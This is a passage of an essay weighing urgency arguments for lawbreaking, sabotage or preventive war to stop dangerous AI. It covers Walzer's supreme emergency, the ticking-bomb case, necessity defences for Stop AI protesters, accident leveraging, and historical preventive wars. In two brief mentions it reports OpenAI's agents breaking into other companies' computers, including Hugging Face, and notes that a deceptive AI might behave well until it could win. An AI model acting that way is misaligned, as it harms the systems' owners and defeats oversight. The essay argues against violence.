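Drawing the red line is just as difficult. If AI could take a project from the line to a decisive advantage in three months, and a rival needed four months to detect the breach, decide and attack, the threat would be useless. An earlier line would leave more time, but it might cover ordinary commercial development. AI companies are automating their research gradually, so there is no equivalent of a nuclear test that everyone would recognise as crossing the line. A state might also believe it was well within the limit when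 its rival thought it had gone too far.

The unilateralist's curse applies here as well. If five states can each sabotage a project, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a harmless one to be a threat, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a state falling behind may be tempted "to act before their window closes". Such a state would want to strike before it had good evidence, because the attack might no longer work by the time the evidence was clear.

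Sabotage is also more likely to delay a project than end it, since developers can keep copies of their models and code elsewhere. If each attack set the work back six months, the attacker would have to strike twice a year. If each attack had a 3 percent chance of starting a war, ten attacks would carry a 26 percent chance of one. The victim also could not always be sure who was responsible, because a training run can fail by accident and AI agents can break into other companies' computers without any government's orders, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. The victim might then retaliate against a country that had done nothing.

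Some precautions would reduce these dangers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states clarify how they would escalate, build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and let inspectors confirm that a project is not dangerous without revealing its secrets. These measures would require rivals to tell each other what they fear and allow some checks on what they are building. That would give them much of what they need for a treaty that limits AI development directly, and each would have less reason to attack.

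## May people break laws or moral rules because time is running out?

A government might break international law by bombing a rival's data centre, or a protester might break local law by chaining an AI company's doors shut, and either could argue that nothing lawful would work in time. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer asked when that argument could excuse a government for deliberately killing civilians.

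### Supreme emergency

Walzer rejected the "sliding scale", on which an army may break more rules the better its cause is. Nearly every army believes in its cause, so the rules would protect hardly anyone. But he thought few people could accept that a government must keep the rules whatever the consequences. In his view, a government may override them in a supreme emergency, when a danger is both imminent and of an extraordinary kind, such as the massacre or enslavement of a whole people. A terrible but distant danger does not qualify, nor does an ordinary defeat, however close.

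Walzer's main example is the British bombing of German cities. After France fell in 1940, bombers were Britain's only means of attacking Germany, and they could operate effectively only at night. A 1941 study found that about two thirds of the planes attacked their target, and that only a third of those dropped their bombs within five miles of it. They could hit nothing smaller than a city, and from November 1940 their orders were to aim at city centres. Walzer thought this defensible while a Nazi victory seemed close and Britain had no other reasonable chance of preventing it. He dated the emergency from the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942.

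The Past's *War Classics* summarises Walzer's argument that Britain had no justification for continuing the mass killing of civilians once Germany was clearly going to lose. But Bomber Command dropped about nine tenths of its bombs after 1942, many of them still on cities. The whole campaign killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians. By the later years Britain had built the planes and trained the crews, and their commander, Arthur Harris, firmly believed in bombing cities. Anyone who asks for emergency powers over AI should therefore say beforehand what would end the emergency, and let someone else decide when that has happened.

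Walzer's critics often call the exception inconsistent with his condemnation of terrorism, which also kills civilians for a political goal. *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”* (Lund, 2011) replies that the exception is tightly limited and fits Walzer's view that political communities have great value. In *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron considers the separate problem that an enemy might invoke the doctrine too. American officials could claim a supreme emergency because they expect a Chinese superintelligence to impose a permanent dictatorship, while Chinese officials could claim one because they expect an American superintelligence to disable their nuclear deterrent. If both acted on these claims, they might start the war that each feared.

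### Can an uncertain threshold be imminent?

Human extinction or permanent tyranny would easily meet Walzer's second condition, but losing the world market in AI chips would not. It is much harder to say whether the danger is imminent, because the point of no return may come years before the harm.

Someone who wants to act early can fairly reply that the harm need not be close. Suppose a kidnapper tells his captive that he will kill her in a week, and the guard falls asleep tonight. Nobody would tell her to wait until the sixth day to break the lock. Only the loss of her last good chance to escape has to be imminent. American law partly accepts this. The Model Penal Code, a template that many states have drawn on, includes a general defence for people who choose the lesser of two evils, and that defence does not require the harm to be imminent.

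But the captive knows who threatens her, when the harm will come, and that breaking the lock will help. People who fear AI have much weaker evidence on all three points. Their forecasts can also shift by years within months, and someone who commits a serious crime because a forecast gave an early date cannot undo it when the forecast changes.

Imminence also matters because a distant danger usually leaves time to try other ways of preventing it. Walzer would not let a government attack civilians if it had a reasonable chance of avoiding the evil in another way. As of the end of 2026, members of Congress have introduced bills to restrict AI, and Anthropic has delayed its next model. These efforts may fail, but someone who expects to reach the point of no return in a year can still try lawful means during that year.

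This standard could also lead people to wait too long, since a point of no return can pass unnoticed. That risk is a good reason to give some public body the legal power to act before the evidence is complete, but a much weaker reason for individuals to take that power themselves, because they can be just as wrong about when that point will come and nobody can overrule them.

### The ticking bomb

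A well-known argument for breaking moral rules comes from the debate about torture. In the story, the police have caught a man who hid a bomb in a city. It will explode within the hour, and he will reveal its location only under torture. Most people who accept the story feel that the police should torture him, and so admit that the rule against torture has exceptions. If the bomb is replaced with a laboratory about to finish an uncontrollable AI, the same reasoning seems to permit sabotage or even murder.

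The philosopher Henry Shue conceded in 1978 that torture would be permissible in a case exactly like this, but he warned against drawing conclusions about real cases from it. In *Torture in Dreamland* (2006), he explained that the story misleads because it stipulates that the police have the right man, that he will quickly tell the truth, and that they will never do this again. Real police have to guess. Suppose they are 90 percent sure that the bomb exists, 90 percent sure that they have the right man if it does, and 90 percent sure that he knows where it is if he is the right man. If there is then an even chance that he tells the truth in time, torturing him has about a 36 percent chance of saving the city.

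A 36 percent chance of saving a city is still worth a great deal, so uncertainty alone does not settle the matter. The legal philosopher David Luban (2005) argued in *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb* that if the numbers justify torturing one man who probably knows about the bomb, they may also justify torturing fifty people of whom one probably knows, or torturing the man's child in front of him. Someone who accepted torture in the original case because of the numbers has no obvious reason to reject it in these cases.

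Luban's other objection is that torture is a practice rather than a single decision. Somebody has to train the interrogators, work out the methods and write the legal opinions, and those people will look for occasions to use torture. In 1987 an Israeli commission allowed interrogators to put "moderate" physical pressure on suspected terrorists, partly because of ticking-bomb cases. The human rights group B'Tselem later estimated that interrogators were using such methods on hundreds of Palestinians a year. Israel's Supreme Court ruled the methods illegal in 1999, although interrogators could still plead necessity if prosecuted.

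An attack on an AI laboratory requires even more guesses than the bomb case. The attacker has to be right that this project would have caused the disaster, that no other project would replace it, and that the developers do not have copies elsewhere. A group that prepared for such attacks would also need recruits, money and secrecy, and would probably not disband after the first attack.

### Distrusting one's own conclusion

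Yudkowsky, who later argued that the first AGI project might have to stop all the others, warned strongly against this kind of reasoning in a 2008 essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. He argued that evolution shaped people to seek power while sincerely believing that they do so for everyone's good. A person who concludes that a good end permits a forbidden act should therefore suspect the reasoning, however convincing it feels. To those who ask him to imagine knowing for certain that one murder would save five people, he answers that a human cannot know this for certain. He adds that an AI without these biases might, and that the murder might then be right for it.

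Suppose, as a rough illustration, that breaking a grave moral rule is justified on only one in 1,000 of the occasions when people consider it. People recognise 90 percent of the justified occasions, but they also mistake 2 percent of the others for justified ones. If they act whenever they are convinced, then in every 1,000 occasions they will break the rule rightly about 0.9 times and wrongly about 20 times. Someone who feels convinced therefore has only about a 4 percent chance of being right, even though people judge 98 percent of all occasions correctly.

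Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can answer that this is not a reason to obey the rule every time. If the one justified act prevents more than 22 times as much harm as each mistaken act causes, people who break the rule whenever they feel convinced do more good than harm on average. Human extinction is far more than 22 times as bad as any single crime. Defenders of the rule must also justify following it into a catastrophe, and they cannot say that the victims do not count because nobody killed them deliberately.

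People have sometimes been right to break a rule because time was running out. In the summer of 1940 Chiune Sugihara, the Japanese consul in Kaunas, Lithuania, wrote more than 2,000 transit visas, mostly for Jewish refugees. Many of the refugees did not meet the conditions his ministry had told him to enforce. He had only weeks to act because the Soviet authorities were closing the consulate. If he had obeyed his instructions, many of the people he saved would probably have died.

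Sugihara broke an administrative rule, and if he had misjudged the danger, he would have issued some unnecessary visas. Mistaken violence over AI could increase the danger it was meant to reduce, for example by driving laboratories into secrecy or discrediting people negotiating a treaty. In the calculation above, suppose each mistaken act raises the chance of catastrophe by just a twentieth as much as a justified act lowers it. Acting whenever one feels convinced then makes catastrophe more likely overall, and the size of the catastrophe no longer favours breaking the rule.

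### Necessity in court

Many legal systems excuse people who break a law to prevent a greater harm. A hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard is the usual example. American federal courts generally ask whether the defendants chose the lesser of two evils, acted to prevent imminent harm, could reasonably expect the act to prevent that harm directly, and had no legal alternative.

Protesters usually fail on the last two requirements. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court considered the case of people who had splashed fake blood around a tax office in Tucson to oppose American policy in El Salvador. The court ruled that the necessity defence is never available to protesters who break a law other than the one they object to. Such a protest can work only by persuading somebody else to act, and the court reasoned that people can always try to persuade Congress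 lawfully. The rule leaves no room for the argument that Congress will act too late, though someone who believes that might find the court's reasoning naive.

State courts have sometimes been more generous to climate protesters. In 2018 a Boston judge found 13 people who had obstructed work on a gas pipeline not responsible by reason of necessity, after prosecutors had reduced the charges to civil infractions. The next year an appeals court in Washington State overturned the burglary conviction of Ken Ward, who had closed a valve on an oil pipeline, because the trial judge had not let him argue necessity. In 2021 the state's supreme court allowed a pastor who had blocked a railway to argue necessity, since his earlier lawful efforts might show that he had no reasonable alternative. Both Washington courts ruled only that the defendants could put the argument to a jury, not that it was correct.

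The clearest AI case so far is that of Wynd Kaufmyn, an organiser with Stop AI, a group that wants a permanent international ban. On 22 February 2025, she and other members chained the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of it, according to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026). Police offered them a public pavement a few feet away, but they refused to move.

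Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that Kaufmyn's lawyer planned to argue necessity and had subpoenaed Sam Altman to testify about the dangers of AI. A court had already quashed that subpoena. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about AI, testified as an expert. In June 2026 the jury found Kaufmyn guilty of all four misdemeanours, but the judge dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of free speech concerns. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* (2026) reports that she was sentenced to 14 days and would serve seven. When she reported to jail in August, Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) called her the first person jailed for protesting against AI.

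Neither CBS News nor Gazetteer SF reports whether the judge let the jury consider necessity, so the verdict may not show that jurors rejected that defense. It would have been hard to prove, because California's standard jury instruction requires defendants to show, among other things, that they acted in an emergency and had no adequate legal alternative. Even a juror who accepted Russell's view of AI could doubt that a chain, which the police cut the same day, was necessary to prevent extinction.

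### Hunger strikes, blockades and attacks

Kaufmyn said before the trial that she was willing to accept the consequences. Supporters of civil disobedience often treat this willingness as a sign of respect for the law, and Walzer asked something similar of statesmen. He held that people's rights remain in force even when a government overrides them, so those responsible must accept the guilt.

Other protesters have broken no law and put mainly themselves at risk. Guido Reichstadter, who also belongs to Stop AI, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in September 2025. He demanded that Dario Amodei meet him, acknowledge the danger to humanity and call for an end to the technology's development. Gazetteer SF reports that he stopped after 30 days without an answer, when his "body was beginning to shut down". Two men also fasted that month outside Google DeepMind's offices in London.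 One of them, Michaël Trazzi, asked only that the company promise to stop building more powerful models if the other leading developers did the same.

A hunger strike is good evidence that someone is sincere, but little evidence that they are right. It also pressures one company to do something that none of the leading companies thinks it can do alone. Trazzi's conditional demand avoided much of this difficulty, because DeepMind could have agreed without falling behind.

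A few people have threatened or used violence. Late in 2025 a 27-year-old member of Stop AI vanished after the San Francisco police warned that he might be a violent threat to OpenAI. Kaufmyn publicly begged him to get in touch and said the group could learn from its mistakes. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Federal prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man from Texas and alleged that he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. According to their complaint, he was carrying a document that discussed humanity's "impending extinction" and advocated killing the heads of AI companies.

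The campaign groups Stop AI and PauseAI both forbid violence. Stop AI accepts blockades and arrests, but PauseAI, a separate international group, requires its protests to stay within the law. These rules cannot stop someone who leaves a group or never joined one, and leaders who say that everyone may die within a few years have to expect a few listeners to conclude that violence is justified. They can reasonably reply that people should be free to warn of a danger they believe in. But they can also explain why violence would fail, which is more persuasive to a frightened person than a bare prohibition. If someone murdered Sam Altman, OpenAI would still have its models, staff and investors, and governments would have a reason to treat the whole movement as a security threat.

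Peaceful lawbreaking has not achieved much yet either. Only one news outlet came to the press conference before Kaufmyn's trial. She has since said that Stop AI is shifting its focus from company executives to the city's legislators.

### Letting small accidents serve as warnings

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) suggest in *AI Survival Stories* that following the ordinary duty to prevent harm could be dangerous. They imagine an AI system that could destroy a small city. A safety technology stops it, so nobody is alarmed and development continues. A few years later, a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the first system had destroyed the city, governments might have banned further development in time.

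An earlier paper, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne's *AI Safety*, makes the point more starkly with the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only let her climb higher before she falls, so it would be kinder to refuse. Similarly, if a serious AI failure is certain and safety measures only postpone it until AI is more powerful, those measures make the first failure worse.

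Each step depends on the failure being certain. If safety measures can prevent the fall, or if researchers can use the extra time to learn how, the chalk may save the climber's life. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety measures can keep up, because people and institutions are fallible and preventing every disaster requires near perfection. They also consider a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. Even if nobody can save the town or the city, it is still right to save the village, although the first explosion will then be larger. Letting the village be destroyed makes sense only if it gives the town and the city a better chance, so the case for tolerating small accidents depends on whether they lead to bans.

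The historical record is mixed on whether deaths lead people to abandon a technology. The fire that destroyed the airship *Hindenburg* in 1937 killed 36 people and ended passenger travel by airship. Cars kill more than a million people a year, and no country has banned them. Airships had few defenders left, and aeroplanes were about to replace them. When people depend on a technology, they tend to demand that somebody fix it. AI looks more like the car in this respect, and the resemblance will grow each year.

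Huge stakes also make the argument dangerously easy to accept. Suppose an accident would kill 100,000 people and extinction would kill eight billion. Counting only those deaths, allowing the accident seems worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in 80,000. Nobody can measure an effect that small, or even know whether the accident would raise or lower the risk. A government might respond to it by banning AI research, or by blaming a foreign power and speeding up its own military programme.

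Cappelen and colleagues recommend "accident leveraging," which means working to turn an accident or near-accident into a ban after it occurs. They do not conclude that people should let any particular accident happen. But they add that people who take this approach seriously may prefer holding companies liable after accidents to licensing models beforehand, since licensing would prevent more of the accidents. That preference is harder to defend than accident leveraging, because it gives up some protection for a political effect that may never come.

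In *Automation and Its Discontents*, a published reply, Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that making serious accidents more likely is permissible for such an uncertain benefit. They also doubt that this would work. Companies can dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, and a very large one may come too late. A deceptive AI might also behave well until it was strong enough to win, so there would be no warning.

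Sterri and Skjelbred propose using anger over lost jobs instead. Mass unemployment would be hard to dismiss as a glitch, and it could draw in trade unions and small businesses, few of which would join a campaign out of fear of extinction. But people who lose their jobs slowly tend to retrain or blame themselves, so the plan needs a sudden shock. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that campaigners might have to support faster automation for a time and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as a basic income. They regard this as less objectionable than allowing accidents, because society already accepts that firms may replace workers with machines.

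They admit that the plan is ethically dubious and could go badly wrong. Sudden unemployment might bring authoritarians to power, increase the risk of war, or leave skilled and angry people willing to misuse AI. One group of campaigners would also have to speed up automation while another organised the workers who lost their jobs. The plan might collapse if the public found out, since a union would be unlikely to trust allies who had secretly tried to put its members out of work.

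Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied that they had never proposed causing accidents, or even allowing them in the morally important sense. They wanted campaigners to make better use of accidents that happen anyway. They know of no case in which labour unrest led to a permanent ban on automation, though New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. Unemployed Americans would also have little influence over Chinese policy. The three authors' most serious objection to building support for a ban through rapid automation is that it might create a point of no return. The more the economy depends on AI, the harder AI becomes to remove, so the plan might make a ban impossible.

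Campaigners can prepare for accidents without wanting any to happen, by drafting laws in advance, pressing companies to report near-misses, and publishing what went wrong. They also don't have to let a disaster happen for legislators to become alarmed. Nobody died when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the break-in helped to alarm legislators, and by the autumn members of both parties were proposing laws to restrict advanced AI. The break-in was only one of several reasons for the proposals, and none of the bills has passed.

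## What happened when governments acted because later would be too late?

Several governments have gone to war because they believed time was short. A preventive attack targets a threat that the attacker expects to grow, while a pre-emptive attack responds to an assault that the attacker believes is imminent. An attack on another country's AI project would usually be preventive, so earlier preventive wars are the best available evidence of how such decisions turn out.

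### Why a state may choose a war that both sides lose

War destroys things both sides want, so two governments should nearly always be able to find a settlement that they both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained how they can fail to reach one even if each understands the other perfectly. A state that is about to become stronger cannot bind itself to keep a bargain made now, because it will be able to demand a better one later. Political scientists call this the commitment problem.

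Suppose a declining state and a rising state dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. If the declining state fights now, it has an 80 percent chance of winning the whole prize for both periods. If it waits until the second period, its chance falls to 30 percent. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 to the declining state.

The most the rising state can offer for peace in the first period is the whole prize, which is worth 1. In the second period, the declining state could expect only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from a war, so the rising state has no reason to give it more. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2 to the declining state, which is less than it expects from war in the first period, so it fights.

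| Outcome | Value to the declining state | Value to the rising state |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Peace without a binding promise | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| A binding agreement that gives the declining state 0.8 in each period | 1.6 | 0.4 |

Both states would prefer the binding agreement to war. But in the second period, the rising state could keep 0.8 by breaking the agreement, compared with 0.2 by honouring it. The declining state can foresee this, so it doesn't trust the offer. Hard bargaining would not prevent war either. The rising state could get 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 by fighting in the second period, so it would never leave the declining state more than 0.4. That would bring the declining state's total to 1.4, which is still less than 1.5.

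As Fearon points out, the declining state in this example goes to war because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger. This happens even though neither state has misjudged the other or plans to attack later.

Raising the cost of war helps less than one might expect, because it also weakens the threat the declining state can make in the second period. If the cost doubled to 0.2, fighting now would be worth 1.4 to the declining state. Peace would be worth 1.1, since the declining state would get only 0.1 in the second period. As long as the rising state sets the terms, war stops being attractive only when it costs the declining state more than 0.6.

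In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues more generally that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting. If war would destroy a fifth of everything in dispute, and both states care about the future almost as much as the present, Powell's formula implies that a state will fight rather than let its chance of winning fall by more than 25 percentage points in one period.

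A credible commitment can remove the motive for war. In the example, peace becomes possible if the rising state can guarantee its rival at least 0.5 in the second period, perhaps because a powerful third country would punish it for taking more. The rising state could also limit its own growth. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 60 percent, the rising state would have to leave it 0.5 even without a guarantee. Fearon sees something like this in the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals make gains too.

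### Germany and the Russian army, 1914

In 1914 Russia planned to add nearly half a million men to its peacetime army by 1917, and was building railways that would bring them to the German border faster. Germany's war plan depended on beating France before Russia was ready, so the railways worried German generals as much as the extra troops did. According to *Preventive War* (Levy, 2011), the generals expected that Germany could beat Russia alone for years to come, but feared that by 1917 it might lose to Russia and France together. The German foreign secretary later said that Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, had urged him in the spring of 1914 to bring about a war while Germany could still win it.

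Russia did have a programme to enlarge its army, but nobody knows how good the larger army would have been or what Russia would have done with it. Germany defeated Russia, whose monarchy collapsed in 1917, but these events happened under the strain of the war, so we can't infer much from them about how strong Russia would have been in peacetime. Germany lost the wider war, in which some nine million soldiers died, and its own monarchy fell in 1918.

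A promise from Russia would probably not have helped. Austrian and German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would support the Slav peoples of the Balkans more aggressively, and that this would break up Austria-Hungary. Russia might have been willing to promise restraint to avoid a war, but Fearon thinks the promise was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

The generals had a window of about three years, but the crisis that led to war lasted only nine days, from Austria's ultimatum to Serbia to Germany's declaration of war on Russia. Van Evera, in *Causes of War* (1999), blames much of this speed on a belief that whoever moved first would have a great advantage. German planners intended to seize the Belgian fortresses at Liège by surprise within days of mobilising. They kept this secret even from Germany's civilian leaders, who went on negotiating as if mobilisation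 would still leave time to talk. Russian leaders, also unaware of the plan, mobilised early without realising that German mobilisation would mean immediate war.

Most historians accept that fear of Russia's growth made German leaders readier to risk war in 1914. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, admitted in 1918 that the First World War had been, in a sense, a preventive war. Historians disagree about how much else was involved. Fritz Fischer argued that Germany wanted war and expansion, while others think its leaders gambled that Russia would back down. Fearon finds it hard to argue that the preventive motive alone caused the war, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands.

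### Japan's oil, 1941

Japan bought about four fifths of its oil from the United States. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the American government froze Japan's assets, which in practice stopped the oil. Japanese naval leaders estimated that their oil stocks would last about two years in peacetime and 18 months in a war. They also expected their fleet's strength to fall from about 70 percent of the American fleet's in 1941 to about 30 percent in 1944, because the United States was building ships so quickly.

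Japan's leaders were largely right about the oil and the ships, but wrong to think that an attack would help. They planned to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, fortify the islands around them and hold out until the Americans grew tired and negotiated. The attack on Pearl Harbor instead made Americans determined to fight on. Japan captured the oilfields within months, but American submarines and aircraft sank so many tankers that by 1945 almost no oil was getting through. Roughly three million Japanese died in the war.

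Japan could also have avoided running out of oil without going to war. The United States wanted it to withdraw its troops from Indochina and China, and would probably have resumed oil sales in return. But Japan's army refused to give up what it had fought for in China since 1937, and its leaders doubted that the Americans would stop there. They saw a choice between a war they would probably lose and a slow decline into dependence.

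Few historians doubt that the oil shortage helped decide when Japan attacked. They disagree more about how far it explains the war, since Japan needed so much oil partly because it was already trying to conquer China. Levy calls Japan an important exception to the rule that weak states seldom attack stronger rivals whose lead is growing. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, describe Japan as weak but rising, and point out that Fearon's and Powell's models predict that such a state would keep the peace while it grew. However, even a state that has been growing for years can panic if its rival cuts off something it needs.

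Acting early had worked for Japan before, when it attacked Russia in 1904 and won the war. Japan's leaders feared that Russia would soon be too strong in East Asia, where it was finishing the Trans-Siberian railway, enlarging its fleet and fortifying Port Arthur. Japan's chief of staff gave his country an even chance of winning if it attacked at once.

### The war America decided against, 1945–1954

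Only the United States had atomic bombs between 1945 and August 1949, and few people expected the monopoly to last. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued several times in those years that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war, and fight if necessary, to make it accept international control of atomic energy. He later denied having said so, then admitted it. The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, asked why people willing to bomb the Russians tomorrow should not do it today, according to an obituary in *Life* magazine.

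*Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper in the Pentagon's online archive, attributes similar reasoning to Winston Churchill and others, who thought Stalin should be stopped as Hitler should have been. Some American officials also supported the idea. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war "to compel cooperation for peace", but the administration disowned the speech. In 1954 a group of military planners proposed that the government consider provoking a war before the Soviet Union had many hydrogen bombs.

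NSC-68, a secret American policy paper of April 1950, warned that by 1954 the Soviet Union might have 200 atomic bombs, enough to do the United States serious damage in a surprise attack. The paper still rejected preventive war. It argued that an American attack would probably not make the Soviet government surrender, that Soviet troops could overrun much of Europe and Asia in return, and that many Americans would find such an attack repugnant. A few years earlier, an attack would hardly have been practical either, since the United States had only 13 atomic bombs in 1947 and about 50 in 1948.

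President Eisenhower wondered privately in 1953 whether an endless arms race might oblige America to start a war at the most favorable moment. The next year he told reporters that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed a preventive war, and his government formally ruled it out. *Historical Trends on Preemption* credits this restraint mostly to moral aversion to starting a war, and partly to the diplomat George Kennan, who argued that Stalin was much less reckless than Hitler. If Kennan was right, America could contain the Soviet Union for decades without having to defeat it.

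The window was real, since the American nuclear monopoly ended and the Soviet arsenal grew roughly as fast as NSC-68 had predicted. The United States did not attack, and no nuclear war followed. The two countries came close in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, so people who wanted to strike early can fairly say that luck played a part. But an attack in 1950 would certainly have killed very large numbers of people, and the disaster it was meant to prevent has not happened in more than seventy years. Historians such as Marc Trachtenberg have found that officials took the idea of preventive war more seriously than the public statements suggest. Since no attack came, these historians are explaining why officials who saw the window closing decided against one.

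### Iraq, 2003

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American leaders promised to strike potential enemies before they could attack, according to a RAND study of the new strategy. In October 2002 President George W. Bush said that the country could not wait for final proof of Iraq's weapons, because the proof might be a mushroom cloud. American intelligence agencies estimated that Iraq could build a nuclear weapon within a year if it obtained fissile material abroad, but otherwise not before 2007.

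United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. They carried out more than 700 inspections and found no sign that the nuclear programme had restarted. Their leader, Hans Blix, asked for a few more months, but the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stocks of chemical or biological weapons. Nearly 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the war and the violence that followed.

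In the closing-window model, waiting had unusually high option value. The inspectors were learning a great deal each month, and even by the American estimate, the chance that Iraq would acquire a bomb in the next six months was small. Supporters of the invasion replied that Iraq had admitted the inspectors only because an army was gathering on its border, and that the army could not stay there indefinitely. That constraint was real, but the American deployment had created it, so part of the hurry to invade had nothing to do with how soon Iraq could build a bomb.

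Historians still disagree about why the United States invaded Iraq. Melvyn Leffler thinks that fear of another attack after 2001 was central, while others put more weight on a wish to overthrow Saddam Hussein or to display American power. Levy writes that American leaders used popular fears of an Iraqi bomb as a main rationale for the war, which leaves open how much those fears motivated the leaders themselves. The belief in a closing window was false, but it probably did influence the decision.

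The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro offer a further explanation, introduced in Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*. A country that wants nuclear weapons has a reason to hold back if it knows its rival will see the programme and attack. War becomes likely when the rival cannot see clearly and has to guess. Saddam Hussein made guessing harder by staying vague about his weapons, partly to frighten Iran.

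### How often do states use a closing window?

The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Levy, who has studied the subject since the 1980s, cannot think of any war that the preventive motive was enough to cause on its own. Both can be right, because a motive can be present in many wars without being enough to cause any of them.

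Richard Ned Lebow concluded in a 1984 article that states rarely go to war to exploit a window of opportunity. But he looked mainly at states with a temporary military advantage, and a state that merely could win a war has a weaker motive to start one than a state that fears for its future. Levy gives examples of states that had this stronger motive and still did not go to war. Britain did not fight the United States to stop it becoming the stronger power around 1900, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to stop them getting nuclear weapons.

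Van Evera disagrees. He calls windows a "potent cause of war" and argues that nine major wars since 1756 plausibly arose from them or from false beliefs in them. He says windows tempt states to attack, make diplomats hurry, and make agreements with a rising rival look worthless. But he also thinks that real windows are rare and imagined ones common. The missile gap was imagined, and so was the "window of vulnerability" of the 1970s, when many Americans feared that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy most U.S. missiles in their silos. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) concludes that the United States had seriously overestimated the Soviet missile force.

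Lebow's and Van Evera's findings can both be true. Suppose, for illustration, that two rivals have a 1 percent chance of war in an ordinary year and a 5 percent chance in a year when one of them sees a window closing. The declining state does not fight in 95 percent of those years, so Lebow would find that states rarely use windows. But four out of every five wars in those years would not have happened without the window, so Van Evera would find that windows are a potent cause of war.

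Dan Reiter found only three pre-emptive wars among 67 wars since 1815: the First World War, the fighting between China and the United States in Korea, and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. People sometimes cite his study as evidence that states hardly ever strike first out of fear, but he counted only wars started by states that believed they were about to be attacked, so the study is little guide to preventive war. Van Evera also disputes Reiter's phrase "almost never". He thinks a cause of three major wars in 180 years deserves to be feared, and he objects that hardly any cause of war works alone.

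Nobody can calculate a reliable rate from these studies, because nobody has a full list of windows. If a government worries about a rival for a year, does nothing and comes to no harm, historians may never hear of it. Suppose there were 100 windows and nine led to war. A historian who studied only the nine wars would find a window before each one, and might conclude that windows nearly always lead to war. Similarly, a politician who remembered only the rivals who later attacked might conclude that waiting nearly always ends badly.

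### When waiting was the mistake

In March 1936 Hitler sent about 20,000 soldiers into the Rhineland, a German region bordering France that treaties required Germany to keep free of troops. France had a much larger army and did nothing. Hitler later said that if the French had marched in, his own troops would have had to withdraw. By 1940 Germany was strong enough to conquer France in six weeks, partly because it had taken over Czechoslovakia and its arms factories. More than 300 of the roughly 2,500 German tanks in that campaign were Czech designs.

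Supporters of early action mention this case most often, and it is a strong one. But leaders had defensible reasons for waiting in 1936. Levy cites Scott Silverstone's argument that British leaders feared an attack would leave Germany as dangerous as before and make the postwar order look illegitimate. The British also expected Germany's lead to be temporary, because they were starting to rearm. By 1940 they had the radar stations and modern fighters that helped them survive.

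British leaders also learned something by waiting. In 1938 Alexander Cadogan, a senior Foreign Office official, still thought it possible that Hitler would stop after taking Austria and the German-speaking parts of Czechoslovakia. Powell argues that after Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, Britain grew surer that Hitler wanted more than it was willing to concede. This information made war more likely because it showed that no acceptable bargain existed. Waiting for clearer facts may therefore sometimes strengthen the case for fighting, and fighting may by then be harder.

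France could also have acted in 1936 without starting the kind of war that Moltke wanted in 1914. It had treaties on its side and could have moved its troops back if Germany withdrew. France missed a chance to take a limited, lawful step, so the case is better evidence for acting early than for acting drastically.

Limited attacks have had mixed results too. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. Syria never rebuilt its reactor, and Islamic State later captured the area, so that attack looks wise in hindsight. Iraq responded to the 1981 attack by starting a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium, and historians dispute whether the bombing delayed an Iraqi bomb or brought it closer. Levy therefore advises asking how soon the target could rebuild, because a few years' delay may not be worth the risk.

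Comparisons to the 1930s have also misled people. After the Egyptian leader Gamal Abdel Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal in 1956, the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, compared him to the dictators of that decade. Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt, and American pressure soon forced them to withdraw. Nasser kept the canal and did not become another Hitler.

### What carries over to AI

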